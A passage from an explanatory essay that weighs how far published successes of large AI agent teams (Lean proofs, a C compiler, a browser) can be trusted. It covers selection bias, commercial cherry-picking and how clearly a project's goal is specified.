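Anyone with enough computing power can run Lean on the published proofs of the two theorems, so the results are hard to dismiss as marketing. They show that a large team of agents can integrate millions of lines of work. They are much weaker evidence of how often such a team succeeds, because a published success looks the same whether it was the first attempt or the tenth. If a method worked only 10% of the time, a company that tried ten projects would still have about a 65% chance of at least one success to publish.

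Companies also have a commercial reason to choose their best results. On the day the 1,000-agent account came out, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) listed the run among the new models' achievements, saying they had "formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours". That phrase omits the 60 statements and the 47 proved facts. Cursor sells coding agents, and its browser is easier to advertise than the long periods when its earlier agents made small, safe changes and no real progress.

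Even so, the developers are fairly open about what went wrong. Lin describes two failed designs before the one that worked, and Carlini lists several things the compiler can't do. These reports of failure are more believable than the reports of success because the developers had little to gain from inventing them. But most are failures that the developers noticed and solved. If a brief left out a requirement that looked unimportant, developers might never notice the omission in a million lines of browser code, whereas a missing condition in a formal proof would stop the work.

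The choice of projects matters as much as the choice of results. A C compiler has GCC to compare against, and both theorems had long human proofs to follow. A browser at least has public standards and many existing examples. Before the agents began, the developers in each case could say exactly what the finished product should do. The hotel owner's project is smaller than any of these, but nobody has written down what the finished site should do, and one of its requirements exists only in an early remark about January.
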